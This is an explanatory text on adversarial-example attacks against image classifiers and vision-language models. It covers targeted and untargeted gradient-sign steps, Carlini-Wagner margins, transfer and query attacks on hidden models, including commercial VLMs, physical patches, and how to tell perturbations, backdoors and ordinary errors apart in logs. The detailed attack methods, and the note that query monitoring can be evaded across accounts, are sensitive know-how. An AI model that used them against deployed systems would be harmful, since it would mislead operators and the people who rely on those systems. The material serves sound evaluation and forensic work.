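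An investigator who finds an FGSM result in a model's safety file can check it with other attacks. If they have the model, they can run PGD from several random starts and then AutoAttack. If they can only submit new inputs, they can try examples built on a surrogate model or an attack like Square Attack that needs only the model's outputs. If any of these attacks causes more errors than the reported FGSM attack at the same perturbation limit, the FGSM result made the model look more robust than it is.

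Reported accuracy is sometimes enough to suggest that a defence was poorly tested. An attack should not raise accuracy, and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing once the limit on pixel changes is large enough to erase the picture. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that limit, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, since this requires changing each pixel by at most 0.5.

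## Forcing a chosen wrong class

The original FGSM is untargeted, so the attacker does not choose the wrong class, which depends on how the model's decision regions lie around the image. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a panda photograph, GoogLeNet's weights determined that the wrong answer would be "gibbon".

Untargeted attacks often produce a wrong class close to the correct one. Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied adversarial examples that fooled both the attacked model and a second one. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the top five predictions for the unaltered image. Many untargeted errors were also classes similar in meaning to the correct one. An attacker who needs a particular error, such as a tank classified as an ambulance, can't rely on untargeted attacks to produce it.

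### The targeted step

For a chosen class $t$, the targeted form of the step is

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

With only two classes this is the same attack as before. Write $d = z_y - z_t$ for the gap between the correct logit and the other one. The two input gradients are then

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) = -p_t\,\nabla_x d \qquad\qquad \nabla_x J(\theta, x, t) = p_y\,\nabla_x d$$

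The two loss gradients point in opposite directions, but the untargeted attack adds its step and the targeted attack subtracts its own, so both change the image by $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d)$.

Rounding can still make the targeted and untargeted attacks behave differently. On the filled-in ballot mark described earlier, the computer rounded $p_t$ to zero, which made the untargeted gradient zero. The targeted gradient is multiplied by $p_y$ instead, which is almost exactly one, so it stays nonzero if the software computes the loss directly from the logits.

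### Three classes

The two attacks differ when there is a third class. Suppose a classifier has three inputs and three classes, A, B and C, and each logit is twice the matching input. The image is $x = (1, 0.5, 0.25)$, its correct class is A, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

| Attack | Signs of the step | Logits for A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2, 1, 0.5 | A, 63% |
| Untargeted | −, +, + | 1, 2, 1.5 | B, 51% |
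| Targeted at C | −, −, + | 1, 0, 1.5 | C, 55% |

Both attacks lower the first input and raise the third, but they move the second in opposite directions because of their effect on B's logit. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits of A, B and C are −0.37, 0.23 and 0.14 for the correct label A, and 0.63, 0.23 and −0.86 for the target C. B's derivative is the same in both cases because B is a wrong answer under either label. The untargeted attack increases the loss and so raises B's logit, while the targeted attack decreases the loss and so lowers it. Raising B's logit takes probability away from A, which is all the untargeted attacker wants, but it also takes probability away from C, the class the targeted attacker wants the model to choose.

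The targeted step also works better for an attacker who wants B. It lowers the third input instead of raising it, and the model then predicts B with 67% confidence instead of 51%, even if the third input cannot fall below zero.

### Why one targeted step often misses

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class, which is much harder when there are many classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner measured the difference. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network output the chosen class. The last column shows results for their own max-norm attack.

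| Dataset | Target class | One signed step | Repeated signed steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Random | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0% | 98% | 100% |

With a thousand classes, a single gradient-sign step almost never reached a random target, even though Carlini and Wagner searched over $\epsilon$ for every image and counted a success however large the change was. A tight perturbation limit therefore does not explain the single step's failures.

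Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a step towards one class may accidentally raise the probability of another, and that this risk grows with the number of classes. The gradient reflects little of this risk because it weights each competing class by its current probability. A class with a probability of 1% hardly affects the direction of the step, even if the step is about to make that class the most probable.

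A small example shows how this happens. A photograph shows a husky, the attacker wants "lorry", and the model also knows the class "bus", which shares many features with "lorry". Two inputs can change by up to 0.5 each, and the logits are

$$z_{\text{husky}} = 4 - 6\eta_1 \qquad z_{\text{lorry}} = 1 + 2\eta_1 + \eta_2 \qquad z_{\text{bus}} = 1 + 2\eta_1 + 3\eta_2$$

At the start the model is 91% confident in "husky", so the gradient depends mostly on the difference between the "lorry" and "husky" scores. Raising either input increases the "lorry" score relative to the "husky" score, so the single step raises both inputs by 0.5. But raising the second input increases the "bus" score three times as much as the "lorry" score, so the model outputs "bus" with 69% confidence.

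An attack with steps of 0.1 begins the same way. After three steps, "bus" leads with 44%, which is now enough to change the gradient, so the fourth step lowers the second input. After eleven steps, the attack reaches (0.5, −0.5), where the model predicts "lorry" with 51% confidence, the highest that any permitted perturbation can achieve.

The logits in this example are linear, so neither curvature nor network depth causes the failure. In a real network, curvature also changes the gradient's direction, which gives PGD and related attacks a second advantage over the single step.

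### The least-likely-class method

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted version of their repeated attack in the same study as the basic iterative method. They wanted more striking errors than one dog breed in place of another, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane, so they picked the class to which the network gave the lowest probability on the clean image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_k\; p_k(x) \qquad\qquad x^{(s+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{(s)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(s)}, y_{LL})\Big)$$

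The step size and number of steps are the same as in the basic iterative method. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label, and for an accurate classifier the least likely class is usually very different from the correct one.

Targeting such a distant class also removed the correct answer more reliably than an untargeted attack did. The figures below, from the larger ImageNet study by Kurakin and colleagues, give the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.3%.

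| Limit (grey levels) | Basic iterative method | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

These figures include every image that lost its correct label, whatever label replaced it. The same is true of the paper's often-repeated claim of misclassification in more than 99% of cases. The 98% in Carlini and Wagner's results better indicates how often an attack can force a chosen class. That attack needed an average limit of 0.03, or nearly 8 grey levels, to reach the least likely class, compared with 0.01 for a random one.

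A single step towards the least likely class can cause many misclassifications without producing that class. The same network misclassified most images after such a step, but Carlini and Wagner's single steps never produced the least likely class. An investigator who sees a strange wrong label therefore can't assume that the attacker wanted it.

### Margin losses and the Carlini–Wagner objective

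Repeated steps usually reach the target, but the choice of loss affects how large the perturbation has to be. Carlini and Wagner kept the form that Szegedy's group had used, a distance term plus a penalty, and replaced the cross-entropy with the gap between logits:

$$\min_\eta\; \|\eta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\eta) \qquad\qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target, and the class that has it can change during the attack. For the husky photograph, $f$ starts at 3 because "husky" leads "lorry" by 3. After the failed single step, $f$ is 1 because "bus" now leads "lorry" by 1.

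With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty becomes constant once the target class has the highest logit. The optimiser then minimises only the distance, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, and shrinks the perturbation until the target's logit is barely the highest. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit by at least $\kappa$. In a two-class model, $\kappa = 5$ means a confidence of at least 99.3%, so the attacker can choose a minimum confidence as well as the class.

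Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. Two of them differ only in whether they compute the same margin from logits or from probabilities. With random targets, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also reached every target, but its perturbations were 25% longer on average.

Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the decision boundary. For one of the losses that use probabilities, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the start and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target class without keeping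 the distance small. A logit margin changes at a fairly steady rate, so one value of $c$ can work throughout. The attack finds this value by binary search, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values.

The difference mattered most against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation divides the network's logits by a constant, here 100, during training but not afterwards. This raised the logits' average total size from 5.8 to 482, so gradients computed through the probabilities vanished, as they did for the ballot classifiers. The logits themselves remained usable, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. The defence had stopped earlier attacks without making the network much more robust.

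They overstate their result when they write that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one grey level. The changes they report average 0.004 for the easiest class, 0.006 for a random one and 0.01 for the least likely, or about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 levels. These changes are still far too small to see.

Cross-entropy also becomes less effective in long attacks, because the error term $p - e_t$ shrinks as the target's probability approaches one and then does little to widen the target logit's lead over the others. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits during such attacks and found that this lead rose quickly in the first few iterations and then levelled off. With a loss that only raises the target's logit, the lead kept growing. A wider lead makes little difference to the attacked network's answer, but it helps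 the image fool another model.

Targeted attacks are also useful to evaluators who don't care which wrong class appears. To find a model's weakest point, they can aim at each wrong class in turn and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as a faster and often less accurate substitute for this. One version of AutoAttack works on the same principle and, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), replaces two of the four component attacks with targeted versions.

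### From noise to a chosen class

A single step does much better when there is no correct answer to overcome. In an appendix to their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues started with random noise and tried to make a convolutional maxout network see a particular CIFAR-10 class in it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\nabla_x\, p_i(x)$$

Here $i$ is the chosen class. The formula uses the gradient itself, although the caption to their sample images describes a step that uses the gradient's sign. They counted an attempt as a success if the network gave the chosen class a probability of at least 50%. Otherwise, they drew new noise and tried again.

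A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. Attempts targeting the frog and truck classes always succeeded. Airplane was the hardest class at 24.7%, but even that took only about four attempts on average.

Without the step, the network confidently assigned a class to 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. It labeled about half of these as frogs and none as trucks or airplanes. Success with frogs is therefore weak evidence of the attack's effect, but for trucks one step raised the rate from zero to 100%.

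These pictures show that a network's confident answer need not reflect anything a person could find in the picture, although they are not strictly adversarial examples, because noise has no correct class. Carlini and Wagner found the same with solid black and solid white images, which they could alter to make an MNIST network output any digit. None of the resulting images looked like the target digit. An earlier, weaker attack had left some target digits recognisable, so a stronger attack may leave an investigator with fewer visible clues.

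### When the target is a phrase

A vision–language model (VLM) gives written answers to questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. The language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, and repeats the process for the next. The attacker's target is therefore a piece of text instead of a class.

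The simplest case is a one-token answer. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* (January 2026) demonstrates this with a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, correctly answered "stop". The attacker could alter only the picture but had gradient access and knew the question in advance. The attack used 20 steps of PGD, with the "stop" logit minus the "go" logit as the loss.

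After four steps, the "stop" logit still led the "go" logit, 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led 13.3 to 9.1, and by the end it led 13.7 to 5.6. Most of the change over the last sixteen steps came from suppressing "stop", since the "go" logit rose by less than two.

The same method made the model answer "eject", a word unrelated to the question. NVIDIA describes the model as a classifier with one class per token. Software written for two possible answers may have no rule for a third.

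For a target text of several tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the attacker lowers the average loss over all of them:

$$J = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P\big(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1},\, x,\, \text{question}\big)$$

Each term is calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier tokens of the target, so one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for the whole phrase. If every token in the phrase reaches a probability above one half, a model that always picks the most likely token will output the whole phrase.

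Success is harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier, because the model may say "cat" when asked for the main object and still describe a dog when asked something else. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) distinguishes a target that describes the whole image from one that answers a single question and leaves unrelated content alone. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) instead aims for one altered image that draws the same response whatever the user asks.

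In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) took 469 pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and tried to make Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, respond to the first photograph as if it were the second. They then asked the model several questions in separate conversations. They counted an attack as a complete replacement only if the model's answers named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the original object was present.

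They compared two attacks with access to the model's gradients. The first used the loss above, with the target's name as the text and "What is the main object in this image?" as the question. The second ignored the text and adjusted the pixels until the vectors that the language model receives from the altered picture matched those from the target picture, position by position. The table gives the results for this matching attack.

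| $\epsilon$ | Model says the target is present | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At 16/255, complete replacement reached 72%. The attack on the text stayed at about 24% from 4/255 onwards. It worked well on the question it had used and on the similar question of whether the target was present, but badly when the model had to describe the picture freely or deny that the original object was there. Its loss rewards the target's name and has no term for the dog, so the model can produce that name and still recognize the dog. The matching attack replaces the dog's vectors with the cat's, which adds the cat and removes the dog at the same time.

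This problem in vision–language models corresponds to a single-step attack's failure to account for a rival class. Another attack in the comparison had the opposite fault. At 16/255, it made the model deny the original object in 31% of cases but name the target in only about 0.5%.

Aligning the image encoder's output also takes less computation than working back through the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses access to the encoder alone to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that these systems are weak mainly because of the encoder.

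A language model graded the answers in Zhang and colleagues' study, and nobody checked its grades against human judgement. The perturbations only had to work on the attacked model, at the original resolution and without compression, so a practical attack would probably need higher limits. The results held up on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, where complete replacement was 33.0% at 4/255, but on LLaVA-1.5 the attack did not converge within the 500 steps allowed.

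Incomplete attacks can mislead too. At 4/255, about 42% of the matching attack's images were only partly successful: the model's answers included the target but also kept the original object or failed to name the target as the main one. Its free descriptions often blended the two pictures into one plausible scene. Even when the attack completely replaced a dog with a cat, the description had a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph. Someone checking that description against the picture would find only the species wrong, since the steps, the sunlight and the animal's position all matched.

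## Attacking a model whose gradients are hidden

A company that offers its model only through a website or an API does not reveal the input gradient. An attacker can still attack the model in two ways. In a transfer attack, they compute signed steps on a surrogate model and submit only the finished image to the hidden one. In a query attack, they send the hidden model many altered inputs and use its outputs to work out which changes help.

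### Choosing a surrogate

The surrogate can be a published network or one the attacker trains on similar data. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), from a few per cent to almost all adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. An attacker who can query the hidden model can also train a surrogate on its outputs. The queries need not be realistic images, because they are meant to locate the hidden model's decision boundary.

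Attacks transfer because separately trained models make many of the same mistakes. In a 2014 test by Goodfellow and colleagues on an ensemble of twelve networks, an attack using only one of the networks was almost as effective as one using all twelve, with an error rate of 87.9% compared with 91.1%. The test makes transfer look easier than it usually is, because the attacker's network was part of the ensemble and the others had the same design and training data.

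A robust model can be a poor surrogate. When the same researchers built FGSM examples on an adversarially trained maxout network, they fooled the original network only 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples built on the original network.

### Overfitting and momentum

An attack that takes repeated steps nearly always beats a single-step attack on the surrogate, the model that supplies the gradients, but it can do worse on any other model. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares this to overfitting, with the surrogate as the training data and the hidden model as the test data. Each extra step fits the image more closely to the surrogate's peculiarities.

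In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) mapped how five ImageNet networks classified images close to a photograph of an anemone fish. Only VGG-16 had a small pocket of wrong answers inside the region it classified correctly. An attack on VGG-16 that stops in this pocket doesn't fool the other four networks.

Dong and colleagues' remedy is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

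$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1} \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its components' absolute values stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the perturbation cannot exceed the limit $\epsilon$.

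Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. The basic iterative method moves the pixel's value up, up, down and up, so it finishes two steps above where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so MI-FGSM moves the value up every time. A brief reversal in the gradient, which may reflect only a local feature of the surrogate, no longer changes the direction in which the pixel moves.

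The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet images that each network misclassified when Dong and colleagues built the attack on Inception v3. Each pixel could change by at most 16 grey levels, and the repeated attacks took ten steps. The network in the last column had been trained with Tramèr and colleagues' method, which uses adversarial examples from other models.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
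|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that stronger attacks tend to transfer less. MI-FGSM is an exception, and avoiding the surrogate's quirks may be only part of the reason. Dong and colleagues point out that its steadier steps also produce a perturbation with a larger Euclidean norm, as in the example above, and that this may itself help transfer.

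### Attacking several surrogates at once

An image that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. Dong and colleagues average the logits of $K$ surrogates,

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z^{(k)}(x)$$

with weights $w_k$ that add up to one, and run MI-FGSM on the cross-entropy loss of the result. Built on one surrogate, the attack fooled Inception v4 between 48.8% and 62.1% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Built on the same three surrogates together, it succeeded 81.2% of the time. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 77.4%, and averaging the losses 72.5%.

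Ensembles of surrogates also weakened adversarial training, a defence that had resisted attacks using single surrogates. With six surrogates and twenty steps, MI-FGSM fooled adversarially trained networks in 23.3% to 40.3% of cases. The surrogates included other adversarially trained networks, so an attacker without any such network might succeed less often. Dong and colleagues won both attack contests of the 2017 competition with this method.

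One network's gradient can be useful against another even though Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles. Two random directions in a photograph with 150,528 components typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, so two gradients with a cosine of 0.03 would be almost at right angles and still have ten times the cosine expected by chance. Liu and colleagues' maps support this reading. For every network, moving the fish photograph along VGG-16's gradient took it out of the correct region sooner than moving it in a random direction did.

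### Why a chosen class transfers less well

An attacker who wants any wrong label only has to push the image out of the region that the hidden model classifies correctly. That region had nearly the same boundaries in all five networks. Forcing a particular wrong class means reaching the region for that class, and the regions for wrong classes differed much more between networks. Three ResNets all first misclassified the fish as an orange when the image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, but further out even these three gave different labels.

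Liu and colleagues measured the gap on 100 images. They built each attack with a multi-step optimiser, using either one surrogate model or four.

| Surrogates | Hidden network made any error | Hidden network gave the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61% to 95% | 0% to 4% |
| Four | 94% to 100% | 11% to 46% |

The ranges cover different pairings of surrogates and hidden networks. The perturbations were large. Attacks using a single surrogate typically changed each component by about 23 grey levels, and targeted attacks using four surrogates changed it by about 30.

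Single-step attacks that use the sign of the gradient did even worse. In the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attack that searches along one line in such a plane will usually miss the chosen label, however far it goes.

Adding momentum did not make targeted attacks transfer reliably to hidden networks. Dong and colleagues ran targeted MI-FGSM with six surrogates and let it change each pixel by up to 48 grey levels. It produced the chosen class more than 99% of the time on the surrogates, but 11.4% to 17.6% of the time on ordinary hidden networks and less than 1% on adversarially trained ones.

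Liu and colleagues also submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Of the images built on four surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For images built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers themselves judged the labels, so these figures are approximate.

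### Estimating the gradient from outputs

A query attack needs no surrogate. If the hidden model returns probabilities, the attacker can measure how a small change to the input alters them. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe the main methods. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, uses finite differences. It changes one component by a small amount $\delta$, sees how the loss responds, and estimates that component of the gradient as

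$$\hat g_j = \frac{J(x + \delta e_j) - J(x)}{\delta}$$

where $e_j$ is 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. A full estimate takes one query for every component and one for the original input. That is 785 queries for the handwritten 3 used earlier and 150,529 for a colour photograph, and the attacker has to repeat them at every step unless they estimate only some of the components.

Random-direction estimates change all the components at once. The attacker draws $m$ random directions $u_k$, each with normally distributed components, and averages

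$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{J(x+\mu u_k) - J(x)}{\mu}\,u_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the probe. Directions that raise the loss get positive weight in the step, and those that lower it get negative weight. The errors cancel as $m$ grows.

For the 784-pixel classifier, 100 random directions would give the correct sign for about 64% of the pixels. A signed step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would then lower the logit by about 1.1, compared with 3.92 for FGSM. With 400 directions, about 76% of the signs would be correct and the logit would fall by 2.06, just enough to reverse the decision. This would take 401 queries, roughly half as many as finite differences need. Later methods need even fewer queries. One reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, and another, SignHunter, estimates only the gradient's signs.

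Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, tries random squares without estimating a gradient and keeps a square only if it lowers the score of the correct class. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, it typically needs a few dozen queries. Attacks that have access only to the model's label usually need thousands, because most small changes don't change the label and so provide no information. These attacks commonly start from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

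An operator can make scores less useful to an attacker without changing any label. Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the logits by a random factor before softmax. For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, a factor of 0.5 gives a confidence of 63% and a factor of 2 gives 98%, but the label is still "cat". An attacker who compares two queries can't tell whether the perturbation or the factor changed the score. The defence doesn't stop attacks that use only labels, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, or images built on a surrogate. Customers also receive the altered confidence instead of the original, and the log may record the altered one too.

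### Decision trees and the missing signal

Many security products use decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether a web address is longer than 54 characters. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed output. If ZOO changes a length of 40 by a tiny amount, the address stays in the same leaf, the output doesn't change, and the estimated gradient is zero. The estimate is still zero when a model adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, unless the change crosses a threshold in one of them.

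Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested how this affects an evaluation. They attacked XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and a random forest, which averages them. Both classifiers detect phishing pages from 48 features. The table gives accuracy averaged over perturbation limits from zero to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

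| Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| Random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Someone who ran only ZOO would conclude that XGBoost was almost invulnerable and safer than the random forest. Square Attack reverses that ranking because it tries changes large enough to cross thresholds. (Although ZOO barely altered XGBoost's answers, it did disturb the explanations of them.)

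Query budgets do not explain the result, since ZOO used 980 queries at each limit and Square Attack only 150. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps did not change its result on XGBoost. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the trees' flat surface, but these tests varied the number of queries, not the probe size $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ would cross more thresholds and might restore some of the signal.

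The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how the attacks would affect the classification of real phishing pages. The features take only two or three values, and a feature that must be 0 or 1 cannot change by 0.3 standard deviations. Rajhans and Khawarev did not require the altered records to be possible. The comparison between attacks still holds, because this was true for all of them.

### Transfer to commercial vision–language models

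Most recent transfer attacks on commercial systems try to make a vision–language model describe one picture as if it were another. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which repeatedly takes random crops of the attacker's picture and a target picture. It adjusts the pixels of the attacker's picture until several public image encoders produce similar vectors for both crops. With an average change of about 8 grey levels per component, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and 29% of the time against Claude-3.5. The rates fell to 82% and 5% with a change of about 4 grey levels, and to 26% and 1% with a change of about 2.

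In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Many image encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops at each step and carries them forward with momentum. Averaging suppresses what is peculiar to one crop, much as an ensemble does for surrogates.

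Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, instead try to find the parts of the picture that matter most. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the original picture, records how a model's descriptions change, and concentrates the perturbation where the changes suggest the model is easiest to mislead. It then runs 300 steps of MI-FGSM on eight surrogate encoders with a limit of 16/255. One version uses descriptions from Qwen3-VL, an open model, and never queries the commercial model.

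| Model attacked | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 95% |
| Gemini-2.0 | M-Attack | 78% |
| Claude-3.5 | M-Attack | 29% |
| GPT-5 | VISTA, no queries | 93% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | VISTA, no queries | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA, no queries | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | 97% |

The set-ups behind these rates differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. The original M-Attack scored 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests and 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The number of surrogates also matters. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports only 65% for M-Attack against GPT-4o with a single surrogate, and 34% against GPT-5-mini.

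Some of these results also rest on a lenient definition of success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count an attack as successful if another model rates the description's similarity to that of the target picture at 0.3 or more, on a scale up to 1. People agreed with these verdicts in 93.7% of 300 cases. But only 10% to 22% of descriptions contained all three keywords chosen for the target, so the attacks often convey its gist without its details.

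Causing any error is still easier than causing a chosen one. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), with a limit of 8/255, Claude-3.5 misdescribed 67% of the altered images but gave the target description for only 26%. Attacks also still overfit to the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that correcting for one surrogate's bias raised the rate of wrong captions from 52.7% to 67.7% on Claude-3.5 and from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o.

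### Printed images and patches

An attacker cannot set pixel values directly when the model receives its images through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether attacks still work under this condition in 2016 by printing altered ImageNet pictures, photographing the prints with a phone and classifying the photographs. When each pixel could be changed by at most 16 grey levels, Inception v3 misclassified about two-thirds of the photographed FGSM images. Images from the iterative attacks survived less often, probably because printing and photography destroy their finer patterns more easily. FGSM's coarser single step can also be an advantage when an attack is transferred from one model to another.

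Later attackers stopped trying to hide the change and used adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that can have any colours but cover only a small part of the scene. The attacker averages gradients over many positions, sizes and angles so that the patch keeps working as the camera moves. People can see the patch, though they may take it for decoration, and an investigator may be able to recover it.

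### What each route leaves behind

A transfer attack may leave only one request in the operator's log, containing an ordinary-looking picture, because the attacker did all the trial and error on their own computer. If they first trained a surrogate on the hidden model's answers, the log may also hold the queries that produced those answers, but these could date from weeks earlier and look nothing like the picture that caused the error.

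A query attack leaves many versions of the same input in the model's query log. With finite differences, each probe differs in only one component from the image whose gradient the attacker is estimating. With Square Attack, the log would contain dozens of copies of a picture with different coloured squares, and the score of the correct class would fall each time the attacker kept a new version. An attacker who sees only labels leaves thousands of images that gradually become more like the original. Systems that monitor query histories check for such runs of similar inputs, although an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

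VISTA's results suggest that an attacker gains little by accepting this exposure. When the attack sent the commercial model 121 queries per image instead of one, its success rate rose from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of these queries were partly covered copies of the original picture. With 100 images per model, the gains in success rate could be partly due to chance.

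## What a record of inputs and outputs can show about a wrong decision

Suppose a camera photographs every vehicle at the entrance to a road tunnel, and a classifier decides whether to raise the barrier. Fuel tankers have to take another route, but one drives in because the classifier labelled it "bus". The log holds the label, a confidence of 97% and a JPEG copy of the picture, in which anyone can see a tanker.

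### Five causes that fit one log entry

At least five things could have produced this entry:

- An ordinary error. The model mistakes a small share of tankers for buses, and this was one of them.
- Unfamiliar conditions. Low sun, spray or an unusual paint scheme made the tanker unlike anything in the training data.
- A perturbed input. Someone altered the pixels between the camera and the classifier, or fixed a printed pattern to the tanker.
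- A backdoor. Someone tampered with the training data so that a trigger, such as a small sticker, makes the model answer "bus".
- A changed model. An update, further training or a corrupted file altered the parameters after the developer had tested them.

Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $x'$ for the picture it received. All five causes lead to the same record:

$$f_\theta(x') = \text{"bus"}, \; 97\%$$

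If the wrong decision was an ordinary error or came from unfamiliar conditions, $x'$ is the image the camera captured and $\theta$ contains the parameters of the model the developer tested. If the input was perturbed, $x'$ is the original image $x$ plus a perturbation $\eta$. If the model has a backdoor or was changed, the fault lies in $\theta$. The log contains neither $x$ nor $\theta$, so an investigator cannot use it to distinguish these cases.

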